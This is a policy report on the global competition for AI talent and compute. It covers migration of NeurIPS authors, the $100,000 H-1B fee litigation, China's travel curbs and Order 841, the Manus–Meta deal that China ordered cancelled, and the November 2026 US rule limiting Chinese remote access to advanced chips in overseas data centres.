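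The American share of sampled NeurIPS authors fell by about a quarter between 2022 and 2025. This seems to be because Chinese universities produced a growing share of authors, and more of these authors stayed in China from the start. Chinese graduates still became a larger part of the American workforce, by 4 percentage points since 2022, because the rest of that workforce shrank faster as a share of the sample. Chinese graduates working outside China fell from about 20% of all sampled authors in 2022 to 18% in 2025.

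It is harder to say why more people stay in China, but the Carnegie Endowment thinks two causes are likely: the Chinese AI industry offers more jobs, and American visas are harder to get, especially for Chinese graduate students in science and engineering. The main restriction on those students is a May 2020 proclamation that bars some who have links to institutions that support China's military from entering the United States. Ma has called for its repeal. In an interview reported by the Greek technology outlet InfoCom, he also said that pay in China has come fairly close to Silicon Valley levels.

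The study doesn't separate the two causes, either of which could explain its figures. The jobs explanation fits the timing well. In 2019, few employers in China offered graduates the chance to train the most advanced models. By 2025 several did, and Chinese graduates could work for them without a second language or a visa. Meanwhile, Chinese researchers in the United States had faced years of visa delays and suspicion. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

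A country's jobs and visas probably matter more than how strictly it regulates AI developers. In Singapore, which has light rules and fairly open borders, the two main universities rose from 25th and 29th to 13th and 16th in Carnegie's ranking of institutions between 2022 and 2025. South Korea also gained, but mainly by educating its own researchers and keeping 77% of them. Europe kept 60%, and both ETH Zurich and the University of Oxford fell out of the top institutions. The EU's AI Act should not be blamed for this, because Oxford is outside the EU and the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began only in August 2025, after researchers had submitted the papers used in the ranking.

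Most authors at the 2025 conference had chosen a country years earlier, as students or new graduates, so the figures mostly reflect the policies of the late 2010s and early 2020s. They cannot show the effects of the American visa fee of September 2025 or the Chinese travel limits of 2026. If those policies deterred someone from starting a doctorate in 2026, that person might be missing from American papers in 2028 and from American company laboratories after 2031.

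### The $100,000 visa fee

The H-1B visa, which Congress created in 1990, lets American employers hire skilled professionals from abroad. Filing a petition used to cost an employer $2,000 to $5,000. On 19 September 2025 President Trump issued a proclamation that added a one-time payment of $100,000 to new petitions for workers who would get their visas at a consulate abroad. The administration presented it as a way to stop abuse of the programme and protect American workers, particularly in science and technology.

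The H-1B visa fee would affect AI researchers unevenly. *The 100,000 Dollar H 1B Visa Fee Hurdle* (Foresight Law Offices, 2026) explains that international students already in the United States are generally exempt if they move directly to an H-1B. Many Chinese AI researchers would mostly avoid the fee because they come for a doctorate first, but it would apply to an experienced engineer hired from Bangalore or Warsaw.

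The effect of the $100,000 fee also depends on the employer's wealth. It is a minor expense for some American technology companies, which have reportedly offered AI researchers tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars. For a university group or a small start-up, it could equal a junior researcher's annual salary. The fee could therefore concentrate foreign talent in the largest companies without greatly reducing the total number of foreign researchers.

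Courts have disagreed about whether the president could impose the $100,000 H-1B visa fee. In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington upheld it in a case brought by the US Chamber of Commerce. On 8 June 2026 a judge in Massachusetts struck it down in a case brought by 20 states. According to National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026), the Massachusetts judge held that the fee was a tax, which the president's power to restrict entry does not allow him to impose, and that the agencies had skipped required rulemaking steps. On 24 July an appeals court refused to suspend this ruling, Raymond (2026) reported for Reuters in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*.

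The president nevertheless extended the $100,000 H-1B fee on 18 September 2026 for another year. On 30 September a California judge also blocked the fee, including the extension, and the government appealed on 9 October. National Herald's *H-1B $100,000 fee case* reports that the California court will hear the government's request to pause the case on 14 January 2027. The Washington case is also on appeal, and the dispute may reach the Supreme Court.

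At the end of November 2026, the government could not collect the $100,000 H-1B fee. According to a law firm quoted in Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump's $100,000 fee*, it had begun to approve some petitions without the payment, although others were still pending after the deadline for fast-track decisions. But a fee that courts have blocked can still discourage hiring. Davies and Mochernak (2026), in *California schools back off from hiring foreign teachers over visa fee uncertainty*, found that schools hesitated to recruit abroad because they did not know what a visa would eventually cost. A small AI company would face the same uncertainty, and would also be up against competitors that can hire immediately in other countries.

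In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security also took a more conventional route and proposed a formal rule, which would charge a fee of $103,265 for H-1B petitions that fall under the annual visa cap. Financial Express' *$100K H-1B visa fee battle escalates as Trump administration fights court rejection* describes the fee as covering every such petition, whereas the law firm Pabian Law (2026) says that it covers certain ones. If the wider reading is correct, companies would also have to pay it for foreign students who graduate from American universities. Universities are exempt from the cap, so they would not pay the fee. A formal rule would answer the objection that officials skipped the required procedure, but not the objection that the fee is a tax.

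For AI, the rules on students may matter more than the fee. A planned rule would have replaced open-ended student stays with a fixed period, generally four years, after which students would have had to apply for an extension. Many American doctorates take longer than that. Jackson Lewis' *F-1 Student Visa Rules* (2026) reports that a federal judge set the rule aside on 16 November 2026, and that another judge suspended guidance limiting internships for foreign students the next day. Both the student and direct H-1B routes were therefore more open in late 2026 than the administration wanted. A visa does not guarantee full access to the work, however. For example, the June 2026 order on two Claude models locked some foreign staff out of their own employer's models.

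### Jobs that move abroad when visas run out

When a government limits visas for foreign engineers, a company with offices abroad can employ the same engineers in Toronto or Hyderabad instead of hiring citizens, as the government may hope it will. Glennon (2024), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, used two changes in the supply of H-1B visas to test how often American multinationals do this.

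The first was a cut in the annual cap from 195,000 visas to 65,000 in the 2004 fiscal year. Glennon found that companies that had relied heavily on H-1B workers expanded their foreign offices more than companies that had used few of them, as would be expected if the cut moved work abroad. But technology companies use many H-1B workers and might have been expanding abroad anyway.

The second comparison largely avoids this problem. In 2007 and 2008, employers requested more visas than the cap allowed within days of applications opening, so the government chose among the petitions by lottery. Two similar companies could apply for the same number of visas and receive different numbers by chance. If the company that received fewer then hired more people abroad, having fewer visas was very probably the reason.

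Glennon found that companies added, on average, somewhat less than half a job abroad for every visa they failed to get. The figure was close to one at the most international companies. The jobs went mainly to Canada, India and China, and the effect was strongest in companies that do a lot of research and development.

These results cover multinational companies in the 2000s and do not isolate AI. A start-up with no foreign office would find it harder to respond the same way. A fee also works differently from a cap, because a rich company can pay it, whereas no company could buy a visa after losing the lottery. But AI work may be easier to move than most, because AI companies do a lot of research and their engineers can use computers in a distant data centre. The largest developers already have research offices in several countries. A lasting fee seems likely to move some AI jobs abroad, but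 probably fewer than one for each worker it kept out.

Moving a job abroad also changes how export controls apply. If a Chinese engineer works in California, her employer may need a deemed-export licence before showing her controlled chip technology. If she works for the company in Shanghai, sending her that technology is an ordinary export to China, which also needs a licence. The company would then have less control over what happens to the files. A visa limit therefore does little to protect technology if the company still wants her to work on it, but protects more if the job disappears or goes to someone in an allied country.

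### China's efforts to recruit and retain researchers

Over the past two years, China has made it easier for foreign scientists to come by introducing a visa for scientists and offering large research grants, according to The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The results so far seem small, which fits the headline and a workforce that is 97% China-educated. The NeurIPS data are too early to show the effects of the newest measures.

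China's visa-free policy was followed by about 14% more joint papers with the countries it covered, so easier entry can help when researchers only need a short visit. But a visa doesn't solve the problems of moving to China for a career. A foreign researcher who moves to Beijing may have to work in Chinese, find a school for their children and leave a professional network behind.

China has made it harder for some of its AI researchers to leave. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that government agencies had begun to require leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad. China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and managers of state companies, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, the Straits Times' version of the report, but extending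 this to private companies was unusual. Officials reportedly chose people by how important their work was to the country as well as by seniority, and it was unclear how many were affected. The ministry responsible for technology and the two companies did not respond to requests for comment.

A second Bloomberg report, in September, said that some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips, according to a summary by the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. The rule was not a general ban, and it was unclear whether it applied to the families of everyone under restriction. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, so the number of people involved is uncertain. Some of the pressure dates back to at least 2025, when the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States.

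State Council Order 841, a published regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026, lets the authorities stop a citizen from leaving China if the person has broken rules on exporting technology in a way that could endanger the country's industrial or technological security. National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* notes that the order sets no time limit for these bans. For people whose illegal activity abroad endangers national security, the ban lasts six months to three years after their return. In some cases officials need not tell the person about the ban, as ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026) reports, so an engineer might learn of it only at the airport.

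The order and the travel approvals work differently, though news reports sometimes treat them as one policy. The order applies to people who have broken a rule. 宋 and 管 (2026) point out in *841 号令深度解读*, an analysis for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, that it adds no general requirement to get approval before leaving. The approvals that Bloomberg described apply to people who have done nothing wrong, and no published law sets out who needs them. China's internet regulator said the order would not affect ordinary travellers, but this is less reassuring for an AI engineer because officials can interpret "technological security" broadly.

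The United States and China now both treat a person's knowledge as something that can be exported. American law mainly controls what an employer may show a foreigner. China's new measures control whether the person who has the knowledge may travel, so they also restrict knowledge that was never on an export list. These travel controls probably stop some transfers of technology, but they can also stop a researcher from giving a talk abroad on published work.

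The travel limits may hurt China's own recruitment. An engineer with international ambitions might leave earlier, before becoming important enough to need permission, and a Chinese researcher in California might hesitate to go home. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that China had done well at bringing talent back but that these returns could now be "one way journeys". Ma made a similar point to a Singapore newspaper, saying that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent, according to Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026). China kept 69% of its graduates in 2025, before most of the new limits existed, so jobs and pay already accounted for much of its success in keeping talent.

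Common safety standards could suffer too, although nobody seems to have measured this. Engineers who know how DeepSeek or Alibaba tests a model are among those most likely to need permission to travel. If officials refuse it, foreign experts will have to discuss safety tests with diplomats and managers instead, or meet the engineers in China.

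## Manus: a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and was sold to Meta

Two of the people whom China kept from travelling in 2026 were founders of Manus, a start-up whose software agent does online research, writes code and prepares presentations with little human help. They had moved the company from China to Singapore in 2025 and sold it that December to Meta, the American owner of Facebook. Four months later the Chinese government ordered the parties to cancel the sale, and they did, even though the buyer was American and Manus was by then Singaporean. Singapore had freely admitted Manus but could not guarantee that its owners would be able to sell it.

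### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Xiao Hong founded Butterfly Effect, the company behind the AI agent Manus, in Beijing in April 2022. Engineers there built the early version of the agent, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer. The founders set up a Singapore company of the same name in about 2023, well before the team moved. Manus launched in March 2025. Within about two months, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment and one of its partners joined the board. The press put the company's value at about $500 million.

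In mid-2025 Butterfly Effect moved its headquarters to Singapore. It kept only core technical staff from its Chinese team and stopped serving customers in China, according to media reports cited in Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and claimed more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions. Key4biz's *Meta, la startup AI Manus torna indipendente dopo il blocco dell’acquisizione* points out that nobody outside the company had verified the revenue figure.

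Meta announced the purchase on 29 December 2025. The companies never published a price, but most reports put it at about $2 billion, and some as high as $3 billion. The deal closed that month and Meta soon absorbed Manus's operations, according to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), by the law firm O'Melveny.

China's Commerce Ministry reacted within ten days, announcing on 8 January 2026 that it would check the deal against Chinese rules on export controls, technology transfer, outbound investment, cross-border data and acquisitions. In March officials called Xiao, the chief executive, and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, to Beijing. Reuters' sources, cited in Quartz (2026), said that both were then barred from leaving the country, but the Wall Street Journal described this as advice rather than a formal ban. On 2 April the Commerce Ministry said that it was not aware of the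 matter.

On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning body, announced the order to cancel the deal. Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that by June Meta had stopped sharing data with Manus and told its staff to phase the product out, and that the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back. Manus announced on 11 August that it would soon be independent, and formally resumed independent operations on 1 September.

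During the separation, Manus deleted what certain customers had created since 29 December, citing regulations in places it did not name. Those customers had until 23 August to make a backup, which they could restore from 25 August. Meta and Manus staff had also worked together for about five months, and the separation cannot undo what they learned from each other. When 聯合新聞網's *拓陸市場？Manus創始人肖弘在北京成立新公司 全資持股主營AI軟體* reported on Manus's return to China, the company had not disclosed how it and Meta would divide their intellectual property.

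### Who owns Manus now

Chinese investors appear to have bought Meta out for roughly what it had paid. According to 凤凰网's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026), Nikkei Asia reported in August that the internet company Tencent would become Manus's largest shareholder, buying alongside the venture capital firms HSG (formerly Sequoia China) and ZhenFund. The Chinese magazine Caixin put the price at $2 billion. All three buyers had held shares in Manus before Meta did.

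The investors seem to have got a good price. Another Chinese newspaper reported that by June Manus had annual recurring revenue of $400 million to $500 million. If so, the investors paid four or five times annual revenue, while Meta had paid about twenty times. But part of the growth came from the support of Meta's advertising system, and Manus may struggle to repeat it alone.

On 8 October the parent company announced a further investment of more than $500 million, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). The Chinese firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also took part. *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) gives a reported valuation of $4 billion, twice what Meta reportedly paid. If the $4 billion includes the new money, the investors bought at least an eighth of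 the company. Meta therefore seems to have recovered its money but missed the doubling in the company's value.

The exact stakes are not public. It is unclear whether Tencent is still the largest shareholder or whether Benchmark still holds any shares. Xiao has also registered a software company in Beijing that he owns outright, and Manus is hiring there to build a product for the Chinese market it abandoned in 2025.

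### Why founders move to Singapore

Chinese founders move abroad partly to reach American investors. Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has restricted some American investments in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or certain AI systems, as Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026). Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* reports that Manus moved to Singapore to avoid this kind of restriction.

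The rewards of moving can be large. The same article describes a Singapore company, with Chinese and Singaporean leaders, that makes software for reading text in images. Its managers think American investors would value it at ten to fifteen times what Chinese investors would. Founders looking for money tend to be optimistic, but even a much smaller gap would justify the cost of moving.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been tightening restrictions on the use of their models in China, a serious problem for a company that builds products with them. Some leading American AI tools are also unavailable in Hong Kong, the more obvious base for a Chinese company going abroad (The Business Times, *Singapore courts AI firms in edge over its rival Hong Kong*, 2026).

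To satisfy American investors, founders have to make the company less Chinese by moving staff, code and control out of the country, but China regulates all of these moves. A company may need a licence before it transfers listed technology abroad, and officials can examine exports of important data and some investments by Chinese residents in foreign companies. Chinese officials therefore have more grounds to object when a company leaves more completely.

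It is doubtful whether Manus broke the technology rules. Zhou argues that its algorithms and its method of coordinating several AI models, developed largely in China, might have needed approval. But China's catalogue of restricted technologies is narrower than people often assume. Chambers notes that the entry on speech technology and AI interaction interfaces covers only those designed specifically for Chinese and the languages of China's minorities. Manus sold mostly to foreigners. The Commerce Ministry said it would assess technology exports, among other subjects, but never announced finding a violation.

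### The legal basis for the order

The only power China has confirmed using is its security review of foreign investment. The current rules date from 2021 and allow officials to prohibit a deal if it counts as foreign investment in China, concerns a sensitive field and gives the investor control. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls the Manus case the first publicly confirmed use of the review to undo a cross-border AI deal.

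Meta's purchase easily meets two of the conditions. The sensitive fields include "key technologies" and important internet products, and Meta gained control by buying the whole company. The definition of control also covers investors who don't own most of a company's shares but can materially influence its technology or staffing.

Meta bought a Singapore company, so it is less clear why the purchase counts as foreign investment *in China*. The likely basis, according to Chambers, is Article 2 of the Foreign Investment Law, which covers foreigners who invest in China "directly or indirectly". On this view, Manus remained a Chinese technology project because the engineers who started it in Beijing continued it in Singapore, so Meta invested in it indirectly by buying the Singapore company. Zhou reaches a similar conclusion and calls the principle "substance over form".

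Both lawyers are inferring the reasoning, because the order gave none. Chambers relies partly on the order's reference to the "Manus project", which might suggest that officials meant something broader than one company's shares. This is weak evidence, because "project" may just mean the deal. The official news agency's English version, Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), refers to "the Manus acquisition project", and 聯合新聞網 uses the equivalent Chinese phrase, 收購項目.

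If a prohibited investment has already taken place, Article 12 of the review rules requires the parties to dispose of the shares or assets and restore the earlier situation. Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law makes the decision final, with no appeal to a court or a higher authority. Before the decision, the parties can negotiate by changing the deal or accepting conditions during the review, which can take 105 working days or longer. Chambers infers that Meta and Manus probably tried and failed to agree terms, but neither the parties nor the NDRC has confirmed this.

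Zhou suspects that officials worried about losing technology, data and skilled staff to an American rival, and about rewarding an attempt to escape Chinese regulation. Those motives are plausible, and Chambers adds another, which is to stop other founders from building a product in China and selling it abroad. None of these motives concerns whether AI agents are safe to use. If officials tested Manus for dangerous behaviour, they published nothing that a foreign regulator could check or adopt as a common standard.

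Other governments also intervene in deals between foreign companies. In 2001 the European Commission blocked a merger of two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, because of its likely effect on the European market. The closest American parallel is TikTok, whose Chinese parent ByteDance had bought the American app Musical.ly in 2017. The United States reviewed that purchase afterwards and in 2020 ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. It eventually forced a restructuring that left ByteDance with 19.9% of a new American joint venture. The American claim was stronger than China's claim over Manus, since ByteDance had bought an American company and TikTok had about 170 million American users. TikTok could also read the government's reasons and challenge them up to the Supreme Court, where it lost.

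### Why the order worked

Manus's remaining ties to people and businesses in China gave the Chinese government a way to enforce a ruling against a Singapore company. In early 2025 Xiao owned 28% of the original Beijing company, and a year later he and Ji were in Beijing and unable to leave. Tencent, one of Manus's main earlier investors, does most of its business in China and has strong reason to stay on good terms with the government.

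Meta could in theory have defied the order and kept the Singapore company, but the company's chief executive and chief scientist would have been unable to travel to its offices, and its founders might have faced further penalties in China. China did not need a Singapore court to enforce the order, because cancelling the sale was the easiest option for the people within its reach.

An open country can therefore give a foreign start-up registration, visas and access to investors, but the start-up may still not be free to sell itself. Singapore's laws do not protect founders who return to China for a meeting, or investors whose other companies are there. A careful buyer will now want Chinese approval before paying for a company like Manus, as Chambers advises. This in effect gives the Chinese government a veto over many sales in Singapore. Buyers will probably offer less when China could block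 the deal, and early investors will expect a smaller return.

### The outbound investment rules of July 2026

China has since made its claim over such companies more explicit through Order 837 of the State Council, China's cabinet, which regulates outbound investment. The order took effect on 1 July 2026, too late to be the basis for the Manus order, but the council had approved it on 17 April, ten days before the Manus order, according to Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment*.

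Earlier rules came from individual ministries and dealt mainly with companies buying shares abroad. *《国务院关于对外投资的规定》新规速递*, from the law firm Han Kun (解, 黄 and colleagues, 2026), explains that the new rules also cover individuals who live in China, and any use of assets, rights, loans or guarantees to gain ownership or control of a foreign business. The government still has to write the detailed rules for individuals. The existing system of approvals and filings remains, but CMS's *China issues new regulation governing outbound investment activities* notes that security review becomes a separate regime. The NDRC and the Commerce Ministry jointly lead it.

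Two provisions are especially relevant to start-ups that move, according to Morrison Foerster's *中国对外投资规则迎来新变化*. One makes clear that limits on technology exports apply when a company transfers technology by selling or licensing a patent, sending technical staff abroad or arranging cross-border training. The other lets Chinese officials review deals and restructurings entirely outside China if they might affect national security, wherever the companies are registered. The firm expects this to make "offshore washing", the use of foreign companies to disguise a Chinese business, much harder to sustain.

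Under the staffing provision, a company in Beijing may need a technology-export licence before it sends engineers who know a restricted technique to work in its Singapore office, even if they take no files or equipment with them. The American deemed-export rule works on a similar principle. The Chinese provision does not seem to cover an engineer who resigns in Beijing and finds her own job in Singapore, though officials might disagree if her old and new employers had the same owners.

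If these rules had applied in 2025, officials could have questioned the founders' shares in the Singapore company, the transfer of technical staff and the sale to Meta. They might still have given permission, but they could have acted before the company left, which would have been simpler than trying to separate two businesses after a sale.

### Was the order a bargaining move?

The order came weeks before a planned Beijing summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, as Quartz pointed out, so China may have wanted something to bargain with. O'Melveny calls the timing "hardly accidental" but links it to the wider contest over AI.

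Most of the evidence points to a settled policy. The Commerce Ministry had announced its assessment in January, and the State Council had already approved the outbound rules. According to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026), China's securities regulator was tightening its treatment of offshore holding companies at the same time. A government that wanted a bargaining chip would have had a reason to keep the deal alive, but the companies continued to separate throughout the summer. The summit might still have influenced the date of the announcement.

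### Chinese founders are still moving

Zhou writes that relocating to Singapore will not succeed if a business remains, in substance, a Chinese strategic asset. The Chinese government describes its policy less restrictively. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said in April that the government supports companies working across borders if they follow Chinese law. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, makes the same point in the title of its commentary, *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI*.

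According to Hindustan Times, founders have continued to leave China, but more discreetly. Some companies now have both Chinese and foreign founders. Other founders arrive in Singapore with only an idea and build the company there, giving up Chinese grants and subsidies. The commercial pressure to leave has grown because Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for AI subscriptions and competitors copy new products almost immediately. Several recent arrivals said reports of travel restrictions on the relatives of AI staff had discouraged them from going back.

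Some prominent AI companies that wanted to list their shares in China have instead moved their holding companies to the mainland from places such as the Cayman Islands. There is no good count of Chinese founders who moved abroad before and after the order, so the order may have reduced these moves without stopping them.

It is less clear whether a relocated company can still sell itself to a large American buyer. Hindustan Times gives no example of such a sale since Manus's. It does report that China has told AI companies to seek permission before raising Western money and has banned exports of some AI technology, including frontier models and source code. Singapore's openness helped Manus get around another country's restrictions, and China tightened its own as a result.

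Singapore has become more cautious as well. According to The Straits Times' *S’pore welcomes genuine Chinese investments, but not abuse of its trusted position*, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that he welcomed genuine Chinese investment but was concerned about companies using Singapore to get around American export controls, mainly those on chips. He announced no new barrier to Chinese founders, and companies that operate in both China and Singapore can still register in Singapore. One such company, which makes software for reading text in images, does most of its engineering through contractors in Chengdu, in south-western China. If an American company tried to buy it, Chinese officials could justify a review with much the same argument they probably used for Manus.

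## American chips in foreign data centres

Chinese companies need an American licence to buy the most advanced AI chips, and the US government usually reviews applications with a presumption of denial. For several years they could instead rent the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore and use them from China over the internet. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence when a data centre outside the United States gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 757 Nvidia H100 chips provide. With that much computing power, a company would need about two years to train a model as large as GPT-4, but it could still do a lot of other AI work. It is unclear whether Congress has given the government the power to regulate rented computing.

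### Why Chinese companies could rent chips

Since late 2023 the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company has also needed a licence to buy the chips. But a Malaysian company could buy them and sell time on them. A customer in Shanghai would upload data and code, train a model on the rented chips and download the result. The chips stayed in Malaysia, and the customer got the same model it would have trained on its own chips.

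BIS had long advised that export law did not cover this kind of service. According to the guidance quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), there is no export because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* traces the position back nearly twenty years, to a time when cloud computing mostly meant running websites and databases on ordinary servers.

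Chinese companies found early on that they could rent chips they could not buy. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlyTek, a speech-recognition company, used Nvidia's A100 chips by renting access through third parties. As chip sales to China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of those chips were probably smuggled into China, but a company that could apparently rent chips legally had little reason to smuggle them. By February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) was calling cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not buy chips.

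Permissive rules in South-East Asia had therefore created a sizeable international business in which local data centres used American chips to serve Chinese customers. These rules had also left the United States with much more control over who owned advanced chips than over who used them.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, based in Singapore, runs data centres in Malaysia and rents computing power to Chinese companies. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Renting out the chips appeared to be legal, but American officials suspect that Megaspeed also sent some of them to China, which would have required a licence. The company denies this.

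Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* summarises a timeline of the case that the Commerce and Justice departments published on 16 November 2026. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Commerce agents and Singapore law enforcement also inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who used to lead it. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation. The departments promised to act on any criminal conduct that "may have occurred", so the claim that Megaspeed diverted chips was still an allegation.

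Singapore's government confirmed in November that it had investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. Malaysia was looking into whether anyone had re-exported chips from its territory.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, resigned on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that Commerce may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. BIS, part of the Commerce Department, announced that the new rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow interviewed for *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) said he had never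 seen a BIS rule that the bureau had not written itself.

The scandal may have determined the rule's timing, but the government was already preparing one. On the day Huang resigned, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were rushing to secure capacity abroad before the rule arrived. The main part of the rule also deals with rental, which Megaspeed did openly, rather than the smuggling that officials suspect.

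### The AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule replaced the much broader AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) but never enforced. The earlier rule would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere, with exceptions that depended mainly on the destination.

Under the system described in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could receive chips without individual licences. Many other countries could expect approval up to a national cap, and the most sensitive countries could expect refusal. Each customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced chips. BIS also added a control on the weights of the most advanced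 closed models.

SIA (2025), the American semiconductor trade association, argued that a worldwide quota system would cover many mainstream products, whatever their use, and undermine American leadership. SIA's members sell chips and so had a commercial reason to oppose quotas, but some allied governments protested too. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced that BIS would rescind the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until the November 2026 rule deleted the country tiers and the control on model weights.

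Poland was not among the eighteen allies, so its data centres would have faced a cap under the old rule. They can now buy unlimited American chips without a licence, unless they also serve large Chinese customers. The new system is therefore more open for most countries than the one the Biden administration planned.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule has two main controls, one based on who uses a data centre and the other on where it is. National Law Review (2026) describes them in the most detail.

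| | Data centres with Chinese customers | Shipments to five countries |
|---|---|---|
| Places covered | Anywhere outside the United States | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| When a supplier needs a licence | The data centre gives companies headquartered in China or another listed country more than 12 million TPP | Any shipment of the listed advanced chips or servers, whatever their use |
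| American-headquartered firms | No exemption | Exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month |
| How BIS decides | Case by case | Case by case |

The listed countries are again Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5, and a parent company's headquarters there also counts.

The duty to check customers extends to the buyer's own customers. Before a server maker sells to a data centre in Johor, it must collect the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls each one, and be able to show them to BIS. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about a prohibited use.

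According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also counts non-Chinese customers that train models for a Chinese company or supply models to one. A Singapore start-up that rents chips to build a model for a client in Hangzhou would therefore use up part of the allowance. A relocated company such as Manus, with its headquarters in Singapore and mostly Chinese investors, would at least have to answer questions about who controls it.

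The control can apply to chips that are already installed, so a data centre that starts serving a large Chinese customer years after buying its chips needs permission for the new use. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions".

The rule exempts data centres that provide computing only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a user sees. The exemption would help Chinese shopping and social media companies, as long as the system does not generate new content and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. But Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) found that the rule's introduction contradicts this exemption by giving operators of these systems 90 days before they need a licence.

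The five-country licence requirement is meant to curb smuggling, but it also favours American cloud companies. If an American company builds a data centre in Malaysia, its supplier only has to send BIS monthly reports, while a supplier to a Malaysian-owned competitor needs a licence. A supplier to a Brazilian-owned data centre in São Paulo now needs one too.

BIS also made it harder for Chinese companies to design their own advanced chips and have foreign factories make them. These restrictions also affect friendly countries. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for chip designers headquartered in Israel unless BIS has already approved them individually, because Israel is outside the group of countries whose designers can qualify as "authorised".

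The new control does not cover data centres in the United States, because the chips there have not been exported. A Chinese company could in principle rent more chips there than in Malaysia without needing this licence, though other sanctions might prevent it.

### What a company can do with 12 million TPP

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives just under 758, so a data centre needs a licence once its Chinese customers use 758 H100s.

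Chips do not run at full speed during training, partly because they have to wait for data from memory and from each other. At 40% of full speed, a reasonable assumption for a well-run project, 758 H100s would perform

758 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.

Over 90 days that comes to about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI has never published the figure for GPT-4, released in 2023, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10²⁵. The same 758 chips would need about 770 days, slightly over two years, to perform that many operations. A Chinese developer that trained a model this way would finish long after its competitors had moved on to newer models.

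The limit applies to computing power, not the number of chips, so newer chips would not help much. National Law Review calculates that a data centre reaches it with 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or with a fifth rack of 72. The limit is less than half the yearly allowance in the AI Diffusion Rule, and WilmerHale calls it "notably low".

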